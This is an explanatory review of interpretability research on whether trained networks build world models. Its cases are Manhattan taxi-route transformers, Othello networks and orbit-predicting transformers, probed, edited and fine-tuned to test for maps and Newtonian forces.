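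The map from the random-walk network looked little like Manhattan. Some of its streets were labelled northwest but ran east, and some would have to pass over others. As a control, the researchers took correct routes and changed directions in them at random, at a rate that matched the network's error rate. The map built from these routes was much closer to the real one.

The control shows that isolated copying errors don't explain the strange map, but the network could still have a good map and sometimes represent its position incorrectly. In the control, the experimenters change one direction in a correct route, and the rest of the route still follows the real streets from the next intersection. When a network has its position wrong, the rest of its route may follow the streets around some other intersection, so the algorithm has to add a stranger connection.

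### Looking for the map in the activations

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, averaged the same random-walk network's activations over many visits to each intersection and subtracted the overall average, which gave one vector per intersection. To read the taxi's position on a new ride, they found the intersection whose average was closest to the current activations. At layer 18, this method was right on at least 90% of visits for 99.6% of the intersections.

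Vafa and colleagues had already used a probe to read the taxi's position with 99% accuracy. Beckmann and colleagues edited the position to test whether the network used it. They put the taxi one move from its destination, then subtracted the vector for its current intersection and added the vector for another intersection, also one move from the destination but in a different direction. In 200 such scenes, the network chose the right move for the new position 93.0% of the time after the edit, 8.0% when the added vector was for a random intersection, and never without an edit. In a larger test of 4,202 intersections, the edit worked at least once for 99.3% of them and more than half the time for 94.0%.

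They also tested whether the network encoded the streets:

- **Legal moves.** They passed each intersection's average activations at layer 31 through the network's output stage. For 99.4% of intersections, this gave exactly the right legal-move set.
- **Steering.** They added an intersection's vector to the activations, gave the network a move, and observed which intersection's vector grew most. It was the correct next intersection for 76.6% of 8,934 streets, and the correct one was among the top five for 93.3%.
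- **Probing.** They trained a linear probe for each direction to predict the next intersection's vector. At intersections left out of the probes' training, 89.2% of the predictions were right.

The probing result is weaker evidence than the steering result, because the vectors also encode latitude and longitude. A probe might find many neighbours by learning to pick points a short distance north or east. Steering depends on the network's own response to a move, so its result can't come from the probe. Together, the tests support the claim that the network has a largely accurate but imperfect map.

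The network also has a separate encoding of the direction to the destination, which Beckmann and colleagues call a goal compass. When they removed it, more than 99% of moves were still legal, but for destinations 18 to 32 moves away, the share of rides that arrived fell from 94% to 23%. The network therefore uses partly different information to follow the streets and to head for a destination.

### Thousands of intersections in a few hundred dimensions

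Each layer of the network has 1,600 activations, so the vectors for more than 4,500 intersections can't all be perpendicular. Networks often store more features than they have dimensions by giving them overlapping directions, which researchers call superposition. Here the overlap is considerable, as 244 dimensions contain 90% of the variance among the intersection vectors, and the average angle between a vector and its nearest neighbour is 48°.

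Overlap between the vectors for different intersections is harmless while the signal for the correct position is strong. Suppose intersection A has the vector (1, 0) and intersection B has (0.6, 0.8). We measure how strongly the activations indicate an intersection by multiplying each activation by the matching number in that intersection's vector and adding the results.

| Signal for A | Noise | Activations | Reading for A | Reading for B |
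|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | none | (10, 0) | 10 | 6 |
| 10 | (0, 3) | (10, 3) | 10 | 8.4 |
| 4 | (0, 3) | (4, 3) | 4 | 4.8 |

When the signal is weak, noise that would otherwise be harmless makes B look like the current position. The network then favours moves that are legal at B, even if the taxi is at A.

Such a mistake matters immediately only if A and B allow different moves. Beckmann and colleagues grouped together intersections that allow exactly the same legal moves, which gave 104 groups. For 91% of intersections, the vector was more similar to its own group's average than to any other group's. So confusing two similar vectors is often harmless. When the network recovered from a mistake, the wrong intersection typically allowed all the same moves as the right one.

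The network can recover from a brief error because it estimates its position by combining the latest move with several earlier positions, including correct ones from before the error. When the researchers removed those positions from the activations for earlier moves, position-decoding accuracy fell from 99.8% to 14.8% on rides of about 30 moves. Keeping only the last six positions raised it to 91.7%.

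The network probably groups intersections with the same legal moves because they require similar outputs. Grouping them reduces the training error even before the network can tell them apart. Beckmann and colleagues suggest that training then preserves the groups because they protect against mistakes, but did not test this by preventing the grouping. Other researchers have seen networks group states by legal moves during fine-tuning and treated it as a weakness.

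### Where the rides go wrong

Beckmann and colleagues use the term "stress test" for the random rides from which the map was reconstructed. These rides start a median of 32 moves from their destination, compared with nine in the training data. The network made an illegal move on 8.5% of them. Of the illegal moves in the stress test, 57.4% came at least 60 moves into a ride, with at least 20 moves still to go. Such situations made up only 5.4% of those in the stress test and 0.1% of those on ordinary rides.

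In these situations the signal for the taxi's position became much weaker. The researchers don't fully know why, but greater distance to the destination contributes. When they replaced only the destination with a more distant one, the signal weakened in 87% of cases.

The researchers sorted 1,681 illegal moves by the network's activations. In 25% of cases, the strongest signal was for a wrong intersection whose vector overlapped with the right one's. In 24%, the right intersection was still strongest, but weaker signals for other intersections favoured the illegal move. In 29%, the position signal was so weak that the strongest vector had little in common with the right one. Another 16% involved a signal to abort, along with unusually high noise. Removing the noise from the position encoding reduced the probability of an illegal move by 63% to 90%, depending on the category. Weakening the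 position signal and adding noise could also produce illegal moves in states the network normally handled well.

The low compression score seems to have a similar explanation. Beckmann and colleagues found that in all 146 pairs of routes they inspected, the network's activations encoded the correct shared intersection at the end of both routes, even in the 94 pairs that failed the compression test. The disagreements arose later, during the continuations. When the researchers kept the routes fixed and only moved the destination farther away, compression fell from 0.983 to 0.167 and illegal moves became much more common. Part of the drop in compression is probably due to the continuations being longer, since there are more steps at which a disagreement can occur.

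### How much the lost position explains

In the most direct test, Beckmann and colleagues reinforced the correct position by adding the true intersection's vector to the activations at layer 11 after every move.

| Test | Without reinforcement | With reinforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Stress-test rides with only legal moves | 91.5% | 97.3% |
| Successful rides with 75% detours | 63.1% | 71.9% |
| Compression | 0.524 | 0.691 |

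The edit shows that the rest of the network often acts correctly when the position is clear. It doesn't show that the network could have avoided these errors unaided, because the edit supplies the answer to one part of the task. It prevented about two thirds of the stress-test failures, but only about a third of the compression failures and a quarter of the detour failures. Preventing some of the remaining failures may require a stronger edit or one at several layers, while others have a different cause. In a larger detour test, the network made an illegal move on 25.6% of rides and stopped in the wrong place on another 10.7%.

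The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Vafa and colleagues judge whether a network has recovered the map by the sequences it allows. The random-walk network fails that test, whatever its activations contain, and someone following its directions would still get lost. But they also attribute the failures to an incoherent internal map, which now looks mostly wrong for this network. It has a good map and uses it, but often loses track of its position on long, unusual rides.

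A similar uncertainty affects their results for large language models. They gave eight models puzzles about three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that fully specified the arrangement, but its compression score was only 0.21 when different statements left the same arrangements possible. These tests used only the models' written answers, so they can't show whether the models represented the possible arrangements poorly or used a correct representation poorly. The models are also several generations old.

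### Networks trained on shortest paths

Beckmann and colleagues applied the same measurements to five networks. The two smaller ones, with 88 million parameters, come from later work on a different training objective.

| Training | Intersections decoded on at least 90% of visits | Next intersection read by a probe | Legal-move sets right | Stress-test rides with only legal moves | Successful detours |
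|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 12.7% | 23.5% | 18.1% | 71.7% | 0.0% |
| Noisy shortest paths | 17.1% | 12.2% | 22.3% | 74.7% | 0.2% |
| Random walks, large | 99.6% | 89.2% | 99.4% | 91.5% | 63.1% |
| Random walks, small | 99.7% | 81.9% | 96.9% | 96.7% | 77.5% |
| Random walks, small, next-latent prediction | 99.9% | 94.8% | 99.0% | 97.3% | 78.5% |

It remains plausible that the networks trained on shortest paths have no map, or a very incomplete one. The low decoding figures exaggerate the problem somewhat, because they depend on the method. In the shortest-path network, a trained linear probe read the position with 92.3% accuracy, while Beckmann and colleagues' usual method reached only 53.9%. But position edits also worked poorly, succeeding in only 26.8% of scenes for the shortest-path network and 31.5% for the noisy one, compared with more than 80% for each random-walk network.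 Both networks trained on shortest paths did encode the direction to the destination, which may be enough to choose sensible turns on familiar routes.

The amount of training doesn't easily explain the difference. The large random-walk network and the noisy shortest-path network have the same design, and the shortest-path network processed more tokens because it went through its data five times. But the random-walk data contains more distinct examples, including turns that no efficient route would take. A network trained only on efficient routes has little need to learn where those turns lead, though a detour can force it to take them.

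Vafa and colleagues made a similar comparison with two Othello networks that Li, Hopkins and colleagues had trained, one on random legal games and the other on championship games. The random-game network scored 0.98 for compression, and at least 96% of its games stayed legal at every rate of detours. The championship network scored zero, and only 5% of its games stayed legal when one move in ten was a random detour.

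Baumgartner, Burgess and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Maps in Language Models*, found a related difference between networks trained on random walks and networks trained to find shortest paths, using small grids of randomly named places. A network trained on random walks encoded coordinates by its middle layers. To test whether it still needed the list of directions, they set the activations for all past directions to zero at a chosen layer. The network failed on loops of four or more steps if they did this in an early layer, but completed them perfectly if they did it at layer 8 or later. Networks trained to find shortest paths depended on the directions throughout their layers. One of these networks was perfect on its usual task but found only 3.6% of paths between opposite edges of a larger grid.

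The random-walk network also used a heuristic when it had little information. After two or three steps, its next move was always valid, often because it reversed the last one. Accuracy fell to 71% at around 11 steps and rose above 96% after 30, once the network had enough information about the grid to use a map. However, Baumgartner and colleagues trained this network to predict every step of a walk and the shortest-path networks to predict only the answer, so the training objective may explain some of the difference between them.

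### Size, depth and training time

The smaller random-walk networks made fewer mistakes than the large one, even though their maps scored about the same. Under the stress test, the large network's activations pointed most strongly to a wrong intersection at 1.52% of steps, compared with 0.56% for the small network with the same objective. The small networks went through the training data six times and the large one only once, so this difference doesn't show that small networks are better at tracking their position.

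In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) found that the small networks they trained usually kept improving after the first pass through the data, so some of the original network's failures may reflect training that ended too early. Adding layers also helped substantially, while adding more activations per layer made little difference. This fits the task, since following a long route takes many dependent steps.

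### Predicting the next activations

Teoh and colleagues changed the training objective as well. In ordinary next-token prediction, a network's final activations only have to determine the next token. A network trained on the five-position walker could give positions 2 and 3 identical final activations if both had the same next-move probabilities, then use the earlier moves to distinguish them when the difference affected a later prediction.

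Next-latent prediction discourages the transformer from giving positions 2 and 3 the same activations. During training, a small additional network receives the transformer's final activations and the next token, and has to predict the transformer's final activations one step later. After "left", a walker from position 2 is at 1 and a walker from 3 is at 2. Positions 1 and 2 have different legal moves, so their activations must differ. If positions 2 and 3 had the same activations, the additional network would receive the same input in both cases and could not predict both results.

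Teoh and colleagues prove that if a network predicts both the next token and its own next activations perfectly, its current activations contain everything in the history that helps to predict the future. The current activations give the probabilities of the next token, and together with that token they give the next activations. Repeating these two steps gives the probabilities for the rest of the sequence. The theorem doesn't guarantee a compact map, because a network that stored the entire history in its activations would also meet the conditions, even if two routes to the same intersection produced very different activations.

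In Teoh and colleagues' Manhattan experiments, next-latent prediction raised compression from 0.65 to 0.71 and success under detours from 85% to 95%. Training a network to predict several future tokens also raised detour success to 95%, but left compression at 0.64. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) reports that predicting several tokens did improve compression with shortest-path data. Teoh and colleagues tested only destinations within 50 moves, while Vafa and colleagues allowed up to 100, so the two groups' scores are not comparable.

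Beckmann and colleagues found smaller behavioural gains on the original tests. Compared with training the same small network on next tokens alone, next-latent prediction raised detour success by one percentage point and compression from 0.523 to 0.556. The clearest improvement was in the network's representation of the streets. The accuracy of the probe for the next intersection rose from 81.9% to 94.8%, which makes sense because the streets determine which intersection follows a move. But in the steering test, the network did worse with next-latent prediction. The correct intersection was among the top five for only 17.5% of streets, compared with 39.7% without it. Beckmann and colleagues trust the probe more because steering gives the network an artificial history with only one earlier position. Because the two tests disagree, the size of the improvement is uncertain.

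Training a network to predict activations accurately doesn't ensure that it learns to do so. In *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) found that agents trained to control simple simulated objects could earn high rewards even when they predicted future activations inaccurately.

Networks sometimes represent different states differently without any extra objective. *Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) trained small transformers on walks that had to end at a fixed point after 20 steps. Because of obstacles, three positions had the same next-step probabilities but different futures. The transformers still encoded the three positions differently. Their first attention layer averaged all the moves so far, which gives the average displacement, so keeping the position was easier than discarding it. The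 walks were very simple, and the experiments did not include changed inputs.

### What the network learned first

Beckmann and colleagues also trained a small random-walk network on next-token prediction and measured its abilities as it learned. The compass error is the typical error in the direction to the destination, and guessing at random would give 90°.

| Training updates | Legal-move sets right | Compass error | Intersections decoded on at least 90% of visits | Next intersection read by a probe | Stress-test rides with only legal moves |
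|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | 86.8% | 24.6° | 8.8% | 20.5% | 3.3% |
| 10,000 | 99.4% | 19.4° | 71.1% | 59.4% | 48.5% |
| 45,000 | 99.4% | 19.1° | 97.6% | 74.9% | 87.0% |
| 300,000 | 98.8% | 18.3° | 99.6% | 82.6% | 95.0% |

The model first learned the legal moves and the direction to the destination, then learned to tell individual intersections apart. The grouping by legal moves was tightest at about 10,000 updates and then loosened slightly as the intersections became more distinct. This resembles other cases in which a network learns a coarse description of the state before the details.

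This order of learning comes from a single training run, and the measurements may exaggerate it. Beckmann and colleagues decoded legal moves from activations averaged over visits to each intersection, which cancels out errors on individual visits, but they decoded position from single visits. After 1,500 updates, the averaged activations gave the correct set of legal moves for most intersections, yet almost every stress-test ride still contained an illegal move.

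The compression metric was misleading early in training. After only 200 updates it was 0.404, not far below its final value of 0.484, although 1.8% of stress-test rides were fully legal. The network can assign the same wrong continuations to two histories, so a high compression score means little until the network can also produce legal routes.

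## Changed tasks: planetary orbits and the laws behind them

The tests on Manhattan's streets changed a network's inputs but kept its task. Researchers can also change the task, since a network that has learned the state of its environment should be able to use that knowledge for a new one. Johannes Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses, which was enough to predict where the planets would go. Isaac Newton's laws gave the same orbits and the forces behind them. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network trained to predict orbits had learned anything like Newton's laws.

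### The inductive bias probe

Their test, the inductive bias probe, relies on fine-tuning, which is further training of a network on a new task. For environments with a limited set of states, it has four steps:

1. Give each state a random label, 0 or 1.
2. Fine-tune a copy of the network to predict these labels from 100 examples. Each example is a history, such as a list of moves, with the label of the state it leads to.
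3. Record the copy's predictions for other histories.
4. Repeat with new labels and a fresh copy, 100 times in all.

There is no single right answer for a state that doesn't appear among the examples, so the probe doesn't measure accuracy. It measures whether the predictions depend on the state, using two scores:

R-IB = E[1(m(xᵢ) = m(xⱼ)) | φ(xᵢ) = φ(xⱼ)]

D-IB = 1 − E[1(m(xᵢ) = m(xⱼ)) | φ(xᵢ) ≠ φ(xⱼ)]

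Here m(x) is the fine-tuned copy's prediction for history x, and φ(x) is the state that x leads to. The term 1(…) equals 1 if the two predictions match and 0 if they don't. E is the average over pairs of histories and over all fine-tuned copies. R-IB is how often two histories with the same state get the same prediction, and D-IB is how often two histories with different states get different predictions.

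Suppose a walker starts at position 1 of a row. Histories A ("right") and B ("right, right, left") both lead to position 2. Histories C ("right, right") and D ("right, right, right, left") both lead to position 3. There are four ways to label the two positions, and a network fine-tuned once on each might make these predictions:

| Labels of positions 2 and 3 | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
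| 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 and 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 and 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 and 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Pairs A–B and C–D have the same state. Over four rows, they give eight comparisons, and the predictions match in six, so R-IB is 0.75. The four pairs with different states give 16 comparisons, and the predictions match in 12, so D-IB is 1 − 0.75 = 0.25.

A network that followed the state perfectly would have an R-IB of 1 but a D-IB of only 0.5, because two states often get the same label by chance. Vafa and colleagues therefore rescale the scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. With balanced labels, the rescaled scores are 2 × R-IB − 1 and 2 × D-IB, and the network in the table gets 0.5 for both.

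Either score is easy to maximise alone. A network that always predicts 1 has a perfect R-IB but a D-IB of zero, while one that guesses at random has a perfect D-IB but a rescaled R-IB of zero.

### Walkers and Othello players

Vafa and colleagues trained five kinds of network to predict the next move of either a walker on five positions or an Othello player, then applied the probe to them. RNNs, LSTMs and the two Mamba designs carry a summary from one move to the next, while transformers have direct access to all the earlier moves. Every network's top predictions were legal at least 99% of the time. For each rescaled score, the table first gives the value for a network fine-tuned from random parameters, then the value for one first trained to predict moves.

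| Network | Walker R-IB | Walker D-IB | Othello R-IB | Othello D-IB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.35 → 0.57 | 0.75 → 0.80 | 0.23 → 0.63 | 0.99 → 0.80 |
| LSTM | 0.46 → 0.78 | 0.72 → 0.92 | 0.44 → 0.56 | 0.68 → 0.61 |
| Transformer | 0.27 → 0.48 | 0.74 → 0.68 | 0.71 → 0.70 | 0.84 → 0.62 |
| Mamba | 0.26 → 0.57 | 0.77 → 0.87 | 0.30 → 0.68 | 0.93 → 0.73 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.24 → 0.62 | 0.79 → 0.86 | 0.47 → 0.65 | 0.90 → 0.69 |

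Learning to predict the walker's moves made every network treat histories with the same state more alike, though none came close to a perfect score. Surprisingly, the untrained Othello transformer did as well as the trained one or better on both scores. The choice of histories may explain this. They were 210 openings with the same ten moves in different orders, along with their shorter beginnings. Two beginnings that contain the same moves often lead to the same board, and an untrained transformer roughly averages the moves it receives, so it could treat them alike without computing the board.

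The trained networks were worse at distinguishing states that allowed the same next moves. The transformer's D-IB was 0.46 for pairs of different Othello boards with the same legal moves and 0.63 for pairs with different legal moves. All five kinds of network had such a gap in both tasks. When the researchers fine-tuned a Mamba network to output the whole board, the boards it got wrong often still had the right legal moves. The taxi network grouped intersections in the same way while still telling them apart. The Othello networks also kept some of the distinction, since a D-IB of 0.46 is well above zero.

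Vafa and colleagues argue that the scores matter in practice because networks with better scores adapt better to useful tasks. They fine-tuned the Othello networks on three new questions about the board, such as which colour has more discs. They summarised the probe by dividing R-IB by 1 − D-IB, and reported correlations of 0.48, 0.65 and 0.96 between this ratio and accuracy on the three questions, but left out the signs. Recalculating the correlations from the published scores of all ten networks gives negative values, so networks with a higher ratio did worse. The untrained RNN has by far the highest ratio, because its nearly random guesses gave it a D-IB of 0.99, and it was among the least accurate on every question.

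Comparing trained and untrained networks is more informative. Learning to predict moves improved accuracy for all five designs on all three questions. When asked which colour has more discs, the transformer improved from 75% to 96% accuracy, although its probe scores had not improved. It had evidently learned something useful about the board that the probe did not detect.

### A different law for every sample

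For the orbit experiment, Vafa and colleagues simulated 10 million solar systems, each with a star and up to ten planets. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on the resulting 20 billion tokens. The model received only the positions of the star and planets at regular intervals and had to predict the next ones. Its predictions for new solar systems explained more than 99.99% of the variance in the true positions (R² above 0.9999). For predictions one step ahead, its mean squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from repeating the previous position.

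The state of such a system consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities of its bodies. These are continuous, so the researchers used a more general version of the probe. They fine-tuned the network on 100 small datasets whose labels were weighted sums of the state, and compared its predictions with those of an "oracle", a simple model that received the true state as input. The network often made similar predictions for orbits in very different states, and different predictions for orbits in very similar ones.

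They then tested whether the network could predict the gravitational force on a planet. Under Newton's law, this force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ is the planet's mass, m₂ is the star's mass and r is the distance between them. After fine-tuning on 1% of the true forces in our solar system, the network predicted the others poorly.

A larger test used 10,000 simulated systems. For each test orbit, the fine-tuning data included the size of the force at two moments, so the network only had to work out the effect of distance. The researchers then applied symbolic regression to five samples of the network's predictions. This method searches for a short formula that fits a set of numbers.

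| Source | Formula for the force, up to a constant |
|---|---|
| Newton's law | m₁m₂/r² |
| Sample 1 | [sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45] / (1/r + m₂) |
| Sample 2 | cos(cos(2.19m₁)) |
| Sample 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| Sample 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| Sample 5 | cos(cos(e^m₂)) |

Three of the five formulas don't include distance. The same search recovered Newton's law in all five samples when run on the oracle's predictions, so the method works when the predictions are good.

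The experiment is good evidence that the fine-tuned network did not follow Newton's law. It only weakly supports Vafa and colleagues' conclusion that the network behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. All five samples came from one fine-tuned network, which is a single function. If no short formula fits that function well, the search may settle on a different poorly fitting formula each time.

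The failure also appeared outside this dataset. A network trained on pairs of bodies with similar masses gave m₁/e^r. Three large language models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) also did poorly when given ten of the forces in an orbit and asked for the other 440. They weren't told that the numbers were forces, and newer models may do better.

### Seven thousand unrelated positions

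*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced the failure partly to how the network received positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins covering 100 astronomical units (1 AU is the distance from the Earth to the Sun). Each bin was a separate token with its own vector, which started out random. The vectors for neighbouring bins were therefore no more alike at first than those for distant ones, and the network had to learn from the orbits which bins were close together.

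It learned this only roughly. When Liu and colleagues trained a linear probe to read a bin's coordinate from its vector in the original network, the probe's R² was about 0.86. For coordinates spread evenly over 100 AU, the typical error is then about 11 AU, more than Saturn's distance from the Sun. Points on a circular orbit came out as four blurred clusters.

To study the cause, they trained small transformers on a simpler problem, a point moving back and forth along a line. The share of variance that the probe failed to explain followed the formula

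1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × V^1.33 / D^1.15,

where V is the number of bins and D is the amount of training data. Doubling the number of bins multiplied the unexplained share by about 2.5, and doubling the data divided it by about 2.2. Making the vectors longer hardly helped beyond eight dimensions. Fewer bins gave a better map, but bins that are too wide make the predictions themselves imprecise.

Liu and colleagues overstate the problem when they call a poor map a "deal breaker" for learning gravity. They reason that the force depends on distance, but the probe read only the vectors that enter the first layer, and the network could convert them into more accurate positions later. Its predictions were so accurate that it must have located the planets well in some form.

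### Noise as a remedy

The network doesn't have to learn a map if it receives the coordinates as ordinary numbers. Vafa and colleagues had tried this but found that bins worked better. Liu and colleagues found out why, using a simpler dataset in which one planet orbits a fixed star.

To predict a long path, a network has to use its own predictions as inputs. With continuous coordinates, each small error shifts the next input slightly away from anything in the training data, which makes the next error larger. The predicted planet often fell into the star or flew off into space. Bins limit this problem because they round every prediction to one of a fixed set of positions.

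The remedy was to add random noise to the past positions during training while keeping the true next position as the target, so that the network learned to correct for slightly wrong inputs. Moderate noise worked best, with a standard deviation of 0.1 for orbits whose semi-major axis (half their longest width) was between 0.5 and 2. With this noise, continuous coordinates gave more accurate paths than bins for every amount of training data. Without it, bins could be more accurate when data was plentiful, as in the original experiment.

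### Two positions or a hundred

Even with these changes, the network didn't represent forces precisely. The last change was to limit its context length, the number of past positions it could use. Newton's laws need only two, because over a short time step Δt,

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt².

Suppose a planet moves in a circle of radius 1 around a star whose gravity gives it an acceleration of 1, and Δt is 0.2. If its last two positions are (0.980, −0.199) and (1, 0), continuing in a straight line would take it to (1.020, 0.199). Gravity pulls it 1 × 0.2² = 0.04 to the left, to (0.980, 0.199), which is correct to three decimal places.

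A network with a longer context can instead fit an ellipse to all the past positions and continue along it. Liu and colleagues trained linear probes to read both kinds of quantity from the activations and reported the best layer for each.

| Positions available | R² for the force | R² for the shape and orientation of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

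Intermediate context lengths gave intermediate results. The networks with long contexts also predicted future positions more accurately, so the network that best represented the force was not the most accurate.

The probe result for the force is less impressive than it looks. Rearranging the equation above gives the acceleration as a weighted sum of the previous, current and next positions. If a network receives the first two, predicts the third accurately and keeps all three in its activations, a linear probe can calculate the components of the force from them, so a high R² is almost guaranteed. Liu and colleagues did not test whether editing the encoded force would change the predicted position.

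### When an ellipse is enough

An undisturbed planet orbiting a single star follows an exact ellipse, and the simulations behind both studies contained only such orbits. Vafa and colleagues left out the pull of the planets on one another. The ellipse rule is therefore never wrong on these data, which makes it hard to call the ellipse a heuristic and the force the real world model.

It also captures the whole state. If the star's mass is known, a planet's position and velocity determine its ellipse, and the ellipse, together with the planet's place on it and direction of travel, determines the velocity. The two descriptions contain the same information but differ in how easily we can calculate other quantities from them, such as the force.

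The ellipse becomes a proxy when the inputs include disturbed orbits. Suppose a passing object nudges a planet after the first 50 of 100 observations. The path is then part of one ellipse followed by part of another, so a single ellipse fitted to all 100 positions will give a wrong prediction. A network that applies the right force to the last two positions will be correct again as soon as both come after the nudge. Liu and colleagues suggest that networks that compute forces should generalise better to unfamiliar situations, but they did not test a disturbed planet. A network with a long context might have learned to give recent positions more weight, which would help it recover.

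The two-position network is also limited, because every star in its training data had the same mass. If masses vary, as they did in the original experiment, the same two positions can lead to different third positions, so the network needs at least three past positions to compute how strongly the star pulls. A rule that assumes one stellar mass is also a heuristic when the inputs include stars of other masses.

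In *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?*, Liu makes the related point that most people can predict the flight of a ball without knowing any physics, probably by extending a curve. This works well for familiar throws but would work less well for a shuttlecock, which air slows much more.

### Does fine-tuning damage what it measures?

In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) object to the test because fine-tuning changes the network's parameters, so a poor result might mean that fine-tuning destroyed what the network had learned. They repeated the orbit experiment and tried several ways of predicting the force, testing each on 50 sets of orbits outside the range of the training data.

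| Method | Correlation with the true force | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on the input | 0.45 | 65% |
| Linear probe on the unchanged network | 0.91 | 25% |
| Fine-tuning the last layer | 0.65 | 45% |
| Fine-tuning the whole network | 0.05 | 82% |

The unchanged network contained much more linearly decodable information about the force than its input did. Fine-tuning mostly altered the later layers. The neurons that changed most there became less correlated with the planet's speed and its distance from the star, but their correlation with mass did not fall. Internò and colleagues argue that the fine-tuning data encouraged the network to drop general features in favour of shortcuts, because every star in the data had the same mass.

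This explanation fits the test on our own solar system, where every planet orbits the same Sun, but not the larger test that produced the strange formulas, because Vafa and colleagues describe sampling stars of 0.5 to 5 solar masses for it. Internò and colleagues also list a learning rate of 0.001 for fine-tuning, twice the highest rate tried in the original solar-system test and five times the rate that worked best. Larger steps are more likely to overwrite what a network has learned, so their choice of rate may have caused part of the damage they measured.

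Their evidence that the network had learned Newton's law is also limited. The best formula they recovered from the probe contained a 1/r² term plus a complicated remainder, and in one of the simpler candidates the force grew with distance. On the real solar system, the probe's correlation fell to about 0.4 for Venus. As with the two-position network, a network that predicts orbits accurately could make the force fairly easy to decode without calculating it from a law. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider show that a model can encode a state accurately but predict its changes poorly. They added errors to the prediction rule of a model that balances a pole on a cart and left its encoding of the state intact. Probes still read the state perfectly, but the model's control of the pole got worse.

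Fine-tuning can also exaggerate what a network had already learned. Internò and colleagues tested networks that had failed to learn a simulation of exploding stars. A linear probe for the gas's internal energy had an average error of 140%, but fine-tuning a whole network reduced the error to 18%. The fine-tuned network had learned the new task from the labels, so its lower error was little evidence of what it had learned before.

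### Better training, better forces

Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, found that changes to a network's original training can considerably affect the result of fine-tuning, which suggests that fine-tuning doesn't simply erase what the network had learned. They trained transformers on coordinates again divided into 7,000 bins, then fine-tuned each whole network on 25 force labels per orbit. They measured the cosine of the angle between the predicted and true forces, which is 1 if the directions match and 0 if they are at right angles.

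| Test orbits | Ordinary training | Relative positions and an extra objective |
|---|---|---|
| As in fine-tuning | 0.337 | 0.544 |
| More elongated (eccentricity 0.45) | 0.308 | 0.508 |
| Star with twice the mass | 0.271 | 0.413 |

The second network received and predicted each planet's movement relative to its star. The extra objective trained it to predict how its own activations for a planet would change as the planet moved, much like next-latent prediction. Neither change gave the network any information about forces, yet it did better on both the original task and the new one than with ordinary training. The force predictions were still far from correct, and they came from a single training run for each design. The test with a heavier star is also easier than it sounds, because doubling the star's mass doesn't change the direction of the force at a given position.

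Training a network to report angular momentum, a quantity that stays constant along an orbit, cut its average squared error on future positions from 0.86 to 0.14 AU² over five training runs. However, this training did not consistently help the network learn forces.

### What a network knows and what it reaches for

Vafa and colleagues defend fine-tuning by arguing that people use large pre-trained networks as a starting point for new tasks, so what matters is how the networks adapt. The inductive bias probe also works however the network encodes the state, for example if it encodes Othello discs as "mine" and "yours", because R-IB and D-IB depend only on whether two states are the same.

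But a good score requires more than a world representation. If a network's final activations contained only the state, two histories with the same state would have identical activations, and a new output layer would give them the same output. Real networks also keep other information, such as the latest move, and fine-tuning on only 100 examples can pick up any of it that happens to match the labels. Fine-tuning may also favour easier features over the state, as in the experiments of Lampinen, Chan and Hermann. An Othello network could therefore track the board, use it to choose moves, and still get a low R-IB.

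The scores also depend on the amount of fine-tuning data. With ten examples, the Othello transformer had an R-IB of 0.86 and a D-IB of 0.36, because it gave similar predictions for nearly all inputs. With 500 examples, its R-IB was 0.58 and its D-IB was 0.85. Neither pair is the network's "true" inductive bias, and comparing networks is meaningful only if they were all fine-tuned on the same data with the same procedure.

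A low score is therefore good evidence of how a network will behave when someone adapts it in a similar way, but it does little to show that the network lacks the state. The results of Vafa and colleagues give anyone who wants to use the orbit network to calculate forces reason to worry, regardless of what a probe can find in its activations. They could first try a linear probe on the unchanged network, which gave much better estimates of the forces than retraining did.

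## Combining the tests to predict failure on unseen inputs

Probes, edits and changed inputs each test something different about a network. Combining them would be most useful if it let researchers predict which untried inputs the network will fail on.

Accuracy on familiar data can't predict failure on unseen inputs. Many different networks fit the same training data equally well, and nothing in the usual procedure determines which one a developer gets. In 2020, Alexander D'Amour and colleagues called this problem "underspecification." They retrained image and language models, changing only the random starting point. The copies scored about the same on ordinary tests but differed much more on inputs chosen to stress them.

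Two explanations of a network can fit the same data but predict different behavior on new inputs. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a translation model trained on data in which every doctor is male and every man is a doctor. A neuron that responds to all of these doctors might represent "doctor" or "male". A sentence about a male nurse could distinguish the two, because the neuron should respond only if it represents "male". The paper argues that researchers should judge interpretations partly by such predictions.

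### Three rules for the same brackets

The 270 bracket transformers that Li, Kaufmann and colleagues trained allow a direct test. In their training strings, comparing the numbers of opening and closing brackets always gave the same answer as checking the nesting. The networks had one, two or three layers, two or four attention heads per layer, and one of three strengths of weight decay, a penalty that pushes parameters towards zero. The researchers trained 15 networks for each of these 18 designs, combining five sets of starting parameters with three orderings of the data. All 270 reached at least 99% accuracy on familiar strings.

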